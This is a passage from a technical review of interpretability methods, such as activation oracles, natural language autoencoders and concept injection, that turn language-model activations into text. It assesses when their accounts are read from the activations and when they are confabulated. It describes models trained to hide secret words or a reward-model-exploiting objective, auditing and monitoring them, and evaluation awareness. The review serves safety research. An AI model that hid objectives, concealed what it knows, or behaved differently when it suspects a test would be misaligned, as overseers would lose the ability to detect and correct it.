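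Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the larger fantasy set to look for the facts in the activations themselves. It was right only 25% of the time on average, about the same as LIT. They suggest this information probably came from the activations, because a probe has no knowledge of its own. That's reasonable, but the probe is a weak positive control. It had to learn from 160 people with 4,096 numbers each, and its training stopped after five iterations. With 40 people in the test, a score of 20% means eight right answers, and the 95% range runs from about 10% to 35%. The probe could hardly have succeeded on countries, since the source itself recalled only 20% of them in this version.

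The experiments don't show that LIT is unable to read planted facts, because they don't distinguish between two explanations for its failure. LIT may have missed facts that a better probe would have found easily, or the facts may have been barely present, in which case even a perfect verbaliser would have failed.

This objection applies less to the conflict result. A weak or missing trace of France in the activations may explain why LIT failed to find "France". But an explainer that was only reporting should then have given no country, or at least not the stereotypical one nearly every time. LIT instead attributed "Pakistan" to the source without any warning that the country came from elsewhere.

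Li and colleagues also point out that their models were small (eight billion parameters) and that they relied mainly on question answering. Larger verbalisers might read better, but they would also contain more knowledge from which to author content.

### Secrets that activation oracles could read

The best evidence that verbalisers can read activations comes from activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled version of PersonaQA, with 100 people, and trained each oracle on an unmodified model, so it could get the facts only by reading activations. The oracles for open models got about 14% of the answers right, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%.

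With Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on LIT's kind of data did poorly, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results. Adding other training tasks improved performance a lot, so some of LIT's failure was probably due to its training. The 14% is modest evidence that the oracles read the activations, though, because Karvonen and colleagues compared them with untrained verbalisers and not with oracles that received no activations. Training may have taught the oracles to give short, popular answers, some of which will be right by chance.

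Their tests with secrets are more convincing. The sources are 20 copies of Gemma 2 from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), each with its own secret word, such as "gold" or "moon". Each copy was trained to help users guess its word without saying it, and the word does not appear in its training data. Karvonen and colleagues told each copy to state its word, took activations from that prompt and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for looking inside the model.

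The same collection includes sources that learned the user's gender but deny knowing it. The oracle identified the gender correctly 97% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a third test, the source received a hidden instruction in a simple code, and the oracle recovered it 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method. This is a weaker blind test than the other two, because any model that can decode the instruction can read it in the prompt. On one of the three tests, prompting the source to finish a sentence like "The secret is" worked better than the oracle.

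*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* repeated the secret-word test on a larger scale, with 6,000 trials for each of four oracles. In one version, the oracle answered freely. In the other, the researchers measured the probability the oracle gave each of the 20 secret words and took the most probable one as its answer.

| Source model | Free answer right | Choice from 20 words right |
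|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 43% | 55% |

Without the activations, an oracle would get the same input for all 20 words, so guessing could be right at most 5% of the time. Rebuilding the text from the activations wouldn't reveal the word either, because prompts such as "Hint me" didn't contain it, and the activations came from the last ten tokens of those prompts, before the source had written any hint. The oracles must have got the word from the source's activations.

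The 6,000 trials covered only 20 words, and accuracy varied about tenfold from word to word. An auditor looking for an unknown secret won't have a list of 20 candidates, so the free answers are closer to real use. Most of the wrong free answers were words off the list, like "secret" and "password", which the oracle often took from its own question. Bigger models weren't consistently easier to read.

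Checking whether repeated answers agree can filter out many errors. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but discarded four-fifths of the cases. Agreement doesn't show that a verbaliser read the answer from the other model, though, because one that always infers Pakistan from the name Mohammad Aziz would also give the same answer every time.

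Oracles can also detect the general topic of a source's fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned sources on risky financial advice, dangerous sports or bad medical advice, then had each write a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The prompt was unrelated to these topics, so the oracle couldn't have inferred them from the text. They gave the oracle the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. Another AI model used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the source had trained on, and on average it identified the topic but not that the advice was harmful. But this model could also question the sources directly, and it did only slightly worse without the oracle.

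### From planted secrets to real ones

A secret word may be much easier to read than a fact about one person. Fine-tuning gives the source a single word to use in every game, whereas a PersonaQA source learns hundreds of facts, each relevant only when a certain name comes up. Bersia and Gaintseva trained sources on five secret words, and in one setting an oracle for the original model named the word 94% of the time. That average includes cases where the source was handling an unrelated request. The oracle was detecting a lasting trace of training, which helps show what a model has learned but not what it is thinking about at that moment. An account like "the model is considering the word *leaf*" could therefore have been wrong when the request was unrelated.

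An oracle's failure to mention something is poor evidence that the source doesn't have it. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained an oracle on the suspect model itself, accuracy fell from 94% to 35%. Oracles trained on a source with a different secret got 71%. When a source had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on one of the words tended to miss that word and find the other. The oracle had taken in the missing word but learned not to say it, since a probe could still find the word inside the oracle, and undoing the training in some of its middle layers partly restored the answer.

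Choosing the wrong layer can have a similar effect. In one check on Qwen3.6-27B, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* found 41% accuracy with activations from three-quarters of the way through the model and 6% with those from halfway. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't pick the better layer the way researchers who know it can.

The secret-word tests also leave out the difficulty that made LIT fail. They are blind tests, and nothing leads the oracle to expect "moon" when the word is "leaf". Real audits are often closer to a conflict condition, because a language model already has expectations about what another model would think when, say, someone threatens to shut it down. Karvonen and colleagues' shuffled PersonaQA sets up such a conflict, for instance by giving someone called Ahmed Hassan an Italian background. But their scores count only the answers that match what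 the source learned, so they don't show how often the oracle gave the stereotypical answer instead.

Li and colleagues suggest a way to test this without planting anything. Researchers could collect questions that two ordinary models answer differently, then give one model the other's activations. If its answers change to match the other model's, it is probably reading the activations.

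## Checking the claims of explainers trained by reconstruction

Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. Researchers don't have known answers for what a model is thinking, so Anthropic trains natural language autoencoders (NLAs) by reconstruction. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in text, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser more when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

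### How an NLA learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both parts from copies of the source. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation h inserted where a word would normally go, and it writes four or five short passages, z. The reconstructor is a copy of the source cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads the passages and produces a list of numbers, AR(z), as long as h. Training tries to make the average squared distance between the two lists as small as possible:

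L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary prediction, with each step moving AR(z) a little closer to h. The verbaliser produces words, which training can't adjust by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that led to good reconstructions more likely.

Researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

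Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA had an error of 0.15, the NLA's FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

These formulas don't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. A verbaliser that starts as a plain copy of the source writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE went up.

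Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by fine-tuning both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They give Claude a snippet of text and ask for the four or five most important things a language model must be "thinking about" where the snippet ends. Claude sees no activations, so the verbaliser is first trained on one model's guesses about another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the request is leading and introduces unknown biases. This first stage gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the reconstruction training that follows, a penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from the style of the summaries.

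### Why reconstruction might keep an explainer honest

There is a good argument that this training should discourage authoring. If the activation represents an oboe and the account mentions a piano, the reconstructor should produce something more like a piano activation, which would be further from the original and earn the verbaliser less reward. Invented content also takes up room that accurate content could use, because the account's length is limited.

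Some evidence supports the argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and reconstructed the activations from what remained. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell true claims from false ones within a single explanation.

Reconstruction training can also remove irrelevant content. In an experiment on starting conditions, cited by Lek and colleagues, researchers had Claude end every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to copy this sentence, which couldn't help to reconstruct any activation because it was the same for all of them. The verbaliser dropped it within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reconstruction training.

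The verbaliser and reconstructor could also have developed a private code, in which ordinary-looking words carry hidden meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the accounts, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows that an account has enough information to pick out the activation, but not that the account describes it correctly. People can pick things out with false descriptions too. If someone at a party mentions "the doctor by the window", a listener can find the right man even if he is a dentist.

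Another objection is that the check isn't independent of the explanation. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "piano" whenever the activation represented an oboe. The reconstructor trains on the verbaliser's accounts, so it would learn to turn "piano" into an oboe activation. The FVE would be excellent, even though a person reading those accounts would be wrong every time.

### How many claims are false

To measure false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each account into claims and check them against that text. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims naming a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the account got the subject right but mentioned a specific chronicle that wasn't in the passage.

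The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, which is a problem for the argument from reconstruction. True claims help rebuild activations more than false ones do, so many steps of training for better reconstruction should have lowered that rate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading accounts for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur in the accounts of several nearby tokens, because these were more often true. But repetition is a limited safeguard, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations, which may lead the explainer to the same guess.

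Lek and colleagues found worse results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Their judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, marked 76% to 93% of claims as contradicted or unsupported by the text, and these claims made up more than half of the words.

They also trained their own NLAs on three open models, using the same recipe, to see what changed during training. As the FVE rose, so did the share of confabulated claims and the number of writing faults, such as unfinished sentences and contradictions. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly, so these figures don't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation, but they do show that an NLA with a high FVE can still confabulate.

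It isn't clear why the rate was flat for the Claude models but rose for the open ones, because the models, the judges and the scoring all differed. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the NLAs for the smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' five tests of how informative the accounts were. FVE is therefore also a poor guide to quality when comparing NLAs for different models.

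The accounts that Lek and colleagues examined were still useful. A separate model that read only the account answered questions about features of the text, such as its topic, tense and sentiment, with 79% to 86% accuracy. It also picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

A rough idea of the topic would be enough to answer many of these questions, so Lek and colleagues added a harder test with pairs of closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". An account that mentions only the lending of a book doesn't show who lent it. At the start of reconstruction training, the judge typically gave the right answer about two to three times as much probability when it had the right account as when it had the account of the paired text. Within a few hundred steps, the ratio was between three and eleven. The accounts were gaining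 specific information during the same training that added more unsupported claims to them.

A reader can do very well at choosing between ten continuations using an explanation that names the wrong king from the right dynasty, but that explanation would mislead a reader who wanted to know which king the model was representing.

### Unsupported by the text or absent from the model

Lek and colleagues' judge compares claims with the text, so it can mark a claim as unsupported even when the model did represent what the claim describes. In the carrot rhyme, for example, the prompt stopped at the end of the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's accounts at that point mentioned a rabbit. A judge of this kind should mark that claim as unsupported, because no rabbit appears in the prompt. But Claude went on to end the next line with "rabbit", and experiments that edited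 the account and altered the activation to match suggest that it had been planning to.

In a similar case, from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a user gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's accounts suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. The transcript doesn't show this, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed it with attribution graphs, which trace the internal features that contribute to an output.

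Claims like these are the reason for having an NLA, but a strict comparison with the text counts them as failures. Verbalisers probably make many of them, because Claude's summaries often covered what a model would expect to come next. Nobody knows what share of the unsupported claims is of this kind. The three wrong names for Jonn Hart would be hard to defend in this way, since the right name had just appeared in the source's input. Quotations that the text doesn't contain would be hard to defend too.

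### NLAs that start from false statements

The researchers who tried the Carthage sentence also tested how far an NLA depends on getting a truthful start. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One began with ordinary summaries by Claude. For the other, they asked Claude for statements related to the text but false. Of a workshop on a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the art came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Both NLAs then went through the same reconstruction training, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored how many of their claims were plausible given the text:

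| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the summaries | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start almost matched the ordinary NLA at reconstruction, even though more than 99% of its claims remained implausible. Training made it more truthful by less than one percentage point and made the ordinary NLA less truthful.

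An NLA may be able to do this because a few true words are enough for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude was making things up, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the passage about that word contains most of the information the reconstructor needs. An NLA trained on only the final passage of each summary reached an FVE of 0.67. The rest of an account could then be almost anything without much effect on the reconstruction.

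Alternatively, the false statements may follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages for texts about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn to treat "Portuguese villages" as a clue to Latin American crafts. The researchers didn't establish which explanation is right, and both could be. They used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration for it, so NLAs for larger models might behave better.

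### The right activation with the wrong claim

Denamganaï compared how well reconstruction identifies an activation with how well it separates true claims about that activation from false ones, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations with chatbots. For each conversation, Denamganaï fed several competing accounts to the NLA's reconstructor and checked which produced the activation closest to the real one.

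In the identification test, the NLA's account of a conversation was compared with eight accounts of other conversations, and it won all 320 comparisons. In the second test, it was compared with copies of itself in which another model had changed one claim. For one conversation, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The original won 60.2% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% range runs from 47% to 73%, which includes 50%, so the result is consistent with guessing.

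A false claim barely increases the reconstruction error because it moves the rebuilt activation almost at right angles to the existing error. Changing one word moves the rebuilt activation by about 1.6 degrees, and the reconstructor already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. These combine roughly like the shorter sides of a right triangle, whose longest side would be only 22.06. On average, a false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, while substituting another conversation's account increased it by 24. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, far more than a false claim did.

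During training, a verbaliser would lose almost no reward by writing "copyright" instead of "trademark". Denamganaï suggests adding a training term that rewards explanations that rule out close alternatives.

Denamganaï tried to make it easy for the test to distinguish true accounts from false ones. The reconstructor trained alongside the verbaliser, so it should decode the accounts better than any other reader, and its output can be compared with the real activation, which a human reader never has. If true and false accounts barely differ in that comparison, a person is unlikely to do better from the account alone.

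In another respect, the test may have been too hard, because it assumes that the NLA's original account is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims in the released NLA for this model were unsupported or contradicted. If "trademark" was already wrong, swapping it for "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, and there is no reason to expect the original to do better. The 60.2% figure may therefore understate how well the reconstructor can recognize a true claim. A fairer test would use only pairs in which the transcript confirms the original claim.

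The sample was also small. According to Denamganaï's judge, only 48% of the one-claim edits changed the meaning, which left 35 conversations with usable rivals. Random word swaps gave results between 48% and 51%, so the 60.2% may reflect a weak signal of truth. All the claims were about the text, not about a model's plans.

### Accounts invented from the problem statement

An NLA's account can include reasoning steps that the source never wrote down. One can check whether these steps come from the activation by comparing the account with what a model would invent from the question and answer alone. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, an Alignment Forum post, makes this comparison on school math competition problems.

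The source models were Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, and they had to answer without writing out any working. The researchers took the activation from the last token before the answer and checked the NLA's account of it for signs of a calculation. In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The account contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2.

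The formula and the 14/7 in the NLA's account don't show that Gemma was in the middle of the calculation, because any language model that can recover the problem and the answer from the activation can fill in those details by itself. The researchers therefore tested whether the real accounts let the reconstructor get closer to the activation than accounts that a model could reasonably invent from the problem and the answer. The invented accounts did just as well.

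This removes the main reason for believing the NLA's accounts, which was that they allow a good reconstruction. It doesn't show that the accounts were inventions. The standard is also loose, because someone who writes enough invented accounts and keeps the best will eventually match any real one.

Wrong answers are a better test, because the source's actual reasoning then differs from the usual solution. One problem asked for the smallest n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. According to the NLA's account, Gemma was looking for the smallest Carmichael number, a kind of composite number that passes a common test for primes, which is 561. This account is weak evidence that the NLA reported Gemma's actual reasoning, because Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the answer. Gemma itself mentioned Carmichael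 numbers in 3 of 10 attempts to invent an account.

The accounts gave a reasonably clear explanation for only two of the 763 wrong answers. The problems may have been too hard for these models, since Gemma and Llama each solved only 45 of the 123 easiest. If so, there would often have been no reasoning to find.

The researchers also tried an activation oracle for another model, Qwen3. When the oracle was given the activations for the words of the problem, it sometimes wrote out a solution even though Qwen3 had got the problem completely wrong. These cases amount to an accidental conflict condition in which the oracle gave its own answer rather than Qwen3's.

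Reconstruction was poor on these problems. A check posted in the discussion compared the NLA with a constant guess, the average activation for such problems, on 39 problems that Qwen2.5 had solved. The NLA came closer to the actual activation on only 10 of them. Much of its error was the same for every problem, and after a correction for this, the NLA beat the constant guess more than three-quarters of the time. An FVE of 0.7 on general text evidently doesn't guarantee a similar FVE on narrower material, which is often what an auditor is interested in.

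### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward, which can fail to credit the verbaliser for correctly narrowing down what an activation could be. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An account that correctly narrows this to "left or right" halves the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to produce a single activation, and left and right average to zero, so the expected squared distance of its best guess is 2 with or without the account.

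The proposed alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor an easier task in which partial information counts. The reconstructor gets the account and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has to remove the noise. Suppose the original activation points right, and the noisy copy points halfway between right and up. Without an account, the best guess is somewhere in between. With the account "left or right", the reconstructor can rule out up and move its guess towards right. The reward adds up how much the account helps over a wide range of noise levels. In this example the account gains about log 2, or one bit, as it should for halving the possibilities.

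The table gives the percentage of claims that were contradicted or unsupported:

| Source model | NLA released by Anthropic | NLA retrained by the usual method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 | 84 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 | 78 | 61 |
| Apertus 8B | None | 81 | 73 |

Flow-NLA's accounts were about as useful as the usual kind for answering questions about the text, and they had fewer writing faults. On two of the three models, they were slightly less useful for predicting whether the source would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

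This is progress, but the new reward mostly stops confabulation from growing. Lek and colleagues report that the usual reconstruction training raised the share of bad claims by up to 11 percentage points over its level after training on the summaries, while Flow-NLA kept it near or below that level. Most of the confabulation must therefore predate reconstruction training. That makes sense, because Claude wrote the summaries with the whole text in view, and the verbaliser had to imitate them from one activation. A model trained to produce specific names and quotations that it can't recover from its input will learn to make up likely ones.

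The argument about the four directions also does not establish why Flow-NLA confabulates less. The new reward still favors anything in an explanation that helps to recover the activation, whether or not it is true. Lek and colleagues warn that differences in how they ran the models limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* addresses the problem more directly by rewarding accuracy. Its first model makes eight attempts to rebuild the source's text from each activation. Another model scores how well each attempt preserves the gist and the details, and a simple program checks names and numbers against the real text. Training favours the better attempts. With Llama as the source, the share of questions a reader could answer from the rebuilt text rose from 46% to 61% over four rounds, compared with 49% for the best earlier verbaliser.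 The trained model also invented patients' names far less often when it read activations from clinical summaries, a kind of text it had not trained on.

This also made the outputs more repetitive, and by the fourth round, 28% of them consisted largely of repeated phrases. A deeper limitation is that a reward for matching the text can't reward a correct claim about something the text doesn't mention, and it would penalize mentioning the rabbit in the rhyme.

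### The hunt for a hidden objective

A practical test of an NLA is whether it helps someone find a problem they don't know about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden objective. Those other researchers had first trained Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which developers often use during training to score a model's answers according to what people are supposed to prefer. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

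The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the suspect model and, in some runs, use an NLA or other tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models, not just notice the chocolate.

In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read the NLA's accounts of the response, some of which described the chocolate as an instance of known reward-model biases. Auditors with an NLA and no access to the training data succeeded in only about 12% to 15% of runs, though this was several times as often as auditors with other tools. When auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training, they found the Oxford study almost at once by searching for "reward model", and the NLA gave them no further advantage. The NLA also didn't help them find significantly more of the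 individual biases.

The audit was not fully blinded, which weakens it as evidence that the NLA was reading activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the verbaliser from a copy of the suspect model, so it had been exposed to the Oxford documents before it was given any activations. They acknowledge that the verbaliser had implicit knowledge of the documents. The Mira Tolland experiment would have had the same problem if the explainer, like the source, had learned her biography.

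An auditor might not mind, because the hidden objective was real, the accounts pointed to it, and Anthropic would also copy the suspect model to build an NLA for a real audit. On this view, the NLA is partly a way to elicit a model's knowledge without the effects of its training to conceal it. The result could be very useful as evidence of what the model has learned, but it would not show that the model was representing reward-model biases when it wrote the recipe.

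Some evidence suggests that the activations mattered. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models as such, and earlier work on the same model had also found the general idea at the earlier layer but not the later one. If the verbaliser had relied only on what it had learned from the documents, the choice of layer should have made less difference. The mentions were also most frequent at the token that marks the start of the model's reply, where the earlier work had often found such features.

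Two further runs would settle much of this. The first, an explainer-only condition, would run the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that had never seen the documents. If the verbaliser's accounts still mentioned reward-model biases, it would be authoring them. The second, a blind condition, would run a verbaliser made from the ordinary Haiku on the suspect model's activations.

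The blind version looks feasible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned copies of the original models, each hiding a secret word. They gave the NLA the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and its accounts revealed the word for most of the copies. These NLAs could not have learned the secret from the fine-tuning, so their success is cleaner evidence of reading than the audit is. However, a single word used in every game is an easier target than a motive, as it was for the activation oracles.

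### NLAs as monitors

An NLA takes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors of longer transcripts have to choose which tokens to examine.

Even so, Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly, because reading what models write may catch fewer problems in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the year to December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted much of its effort from explaining neural networks completely to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to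 18 months.

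## Tests that change the source and see whether the account follows

Planting a fact by fine-tuning takes time and may also change other things about the source. Researchers can instead alter a model's activations while it runs by adding a chosen vector (a list of numbers as long as an activation) at one layer. They leave the prompt unchanged and check whether the account changes to match. If the explainer has no other way to learn what they added, an account that names it must be based on the activations.

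Researchers need to rule out other reasons the account might change, including anything the source writes under the vector's influence. When a model describes itself, the vector also makes certain words more likely, whether or not the model has recognized anything. Any large enough disturbance can make a model behave oddly, so researchers need a control in which they add a vector of the same length in a random direction. If the account changes just as much, the disturbance caused the change, not the original vector's meaning.

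### Asking a model what was added to its activations

In concept injection, the model is both source and explainer. Lindsey prompted Claude models with "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words to get a vector for that word's concept. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Lindsey injected the vector from just before the question until the end of the answer.

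At the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Claude models in public use made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, so their false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

Lindsey checked whether the vectors simply made Claude say "yes" more often, and they didn't on unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The vectors might also have made Claude more likely to bring up the concept, with claiming to detect a thought serving as a way to do so. But the detection rate was still 18% when Lindsey invited Claude to talk about any concept if it detected nothing.

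Random vectors had to be about four times as strong before Claude detected any, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. It still named concepts, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Nobody knows what a random vector means, if anything, but Lindsey suspects that Claude made these names up. Even if it did, it could still have detected the vectors themselves.

### Noticing something odd and guessing what it is

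Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two very large models. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested six smaller models that can also process images, and only Gemma 3 did well. The table gives the best rates for each model:

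| Model | Noticed an injection | Named it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, shown a blank image | 45% | 35% | 3 of 972 |

The two large models detected injected concepts far more often than they could name them. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, so on their account the detection is reported but the name is often authored.

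Even correct names may not show that the model read the concept. A "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely in any sentence, so a model that has detected something odd may say "bread" without having identified the concept. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to answer. Qwen still detected almost as many injections, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also tended to appear later in its answers than wrong ones, possibly because the vector took time to outweigh the model's tendency to say "apple".

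The result for Gemma is harder to explain this way. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected the same vectors but asked only for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma gave the concept's exact name 3% of the time, compared with 31% when they asked about a thought. An urge to say the word should have shown up with both prompts. But the wording of such a baseline matters a lot. With nothing injected, Qwen gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to "name a word" and about 2% when asked for the first word that comes to mind. Gemma might have named the concept more often if the request had been worded differently.

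Two papers question whether models really detect injected thoughts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a study of small open models, found that an injection raised the probability of "yes" regardless of the concept. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) likewise attributes apparent detection to a general shift towards "yes". Larger models also show this tendency. At one setting, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so a tendency to agree probably explains only some of its detections.

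*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a habit of answering "yes" doesn't help. The researchers added a concept vector to the model's activations at one of ten positions in a prompt, without changing the words, and the model had to say which position or answer "none". Three open models averaged 44%, 54% and 66% correct, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. With random vectors of the same length, the models scored below 10%, so the size of the disturbance can't explain their success. The researchers had kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the scores would be lower for concepts in general. Still, a model would have difficulty reaching these scores without any information from the altered activations.

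The models may be detecting something broader than an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called this an injected thought. Even when the models had the option to answer that the text had been manipulated, they failed to distinguish manipulated text from injected thoughts. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularities in general rather than specifically monitoring their own states.

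Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change still counts as introspection if the report depends on that change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. This disagreement matters less for judging an explainer, because a model that reports an injection after reading a strange prompt has made up the cause, even if it is right that its state is unusual.

Training also affects how often a model reports noticing something. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that, before chat training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. When they removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests from the finished chat model, detection rose from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%. Models learn in training to deny having thoughts, so a "no" from the ordinary chat model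 is weak evidence that it registered nothing.

A competing source of content can make the accounts much less accurate. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma a picture of an unrelated object, it named the injected concept correctly in only 3% of trials, compared with 35% when they showed it a blank image. Stronger injections led Gemma to describe the concept as something visible in the blank image, which it did in 51% of trials at double the usual strength. With one rewording of the prompt, Gemma reported injected thoughts for 93% of pictures when the researchers had injected nothing. These "thoughts" were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. A false-alarm rate measured with one prompt therefore may not hold for another.

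### Changing how much a model suspects a test

Injection is easier to interpret when the explainer is a separate model, because the explainer can't name the concept merely because the injection made the source model more likely to say the word. Bazzani and Mossing test NLAs by adding concept vectors to Qwen while it processes web documents and counting how often the NLA's accounts mention the concept. They excluded xylophones because that vector didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones, so an NLA's failure to mention them would have been uninformative.

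Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave an NLA activations that no text had produced. They combined the activations of three words arithmetically to point to a fourth, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman" making "queen". In cases where one input word's activation alone never led the NLA to mention the fourth word, the combined activation still led it to mention that word in 77% to 82% of accounts.

Neither experiment tests a state that an auditor would worry about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to test one such state, evaluation awareness, which is a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They changed things that ought to make Claude Opus 4.6 more or less suspicious and checked whether the NLA's accounts changed too. For each of Claude's responses, they took accounts at 50 random tokens and counted the response as suspicious if a grading model found signs of suspicion in any of the accounts.

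The researchers first compared 16 evaluations with real use. The accounts indicated that Claude suspected a test in 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and in both the user was designing an evaluation. The rate was above 5% for ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

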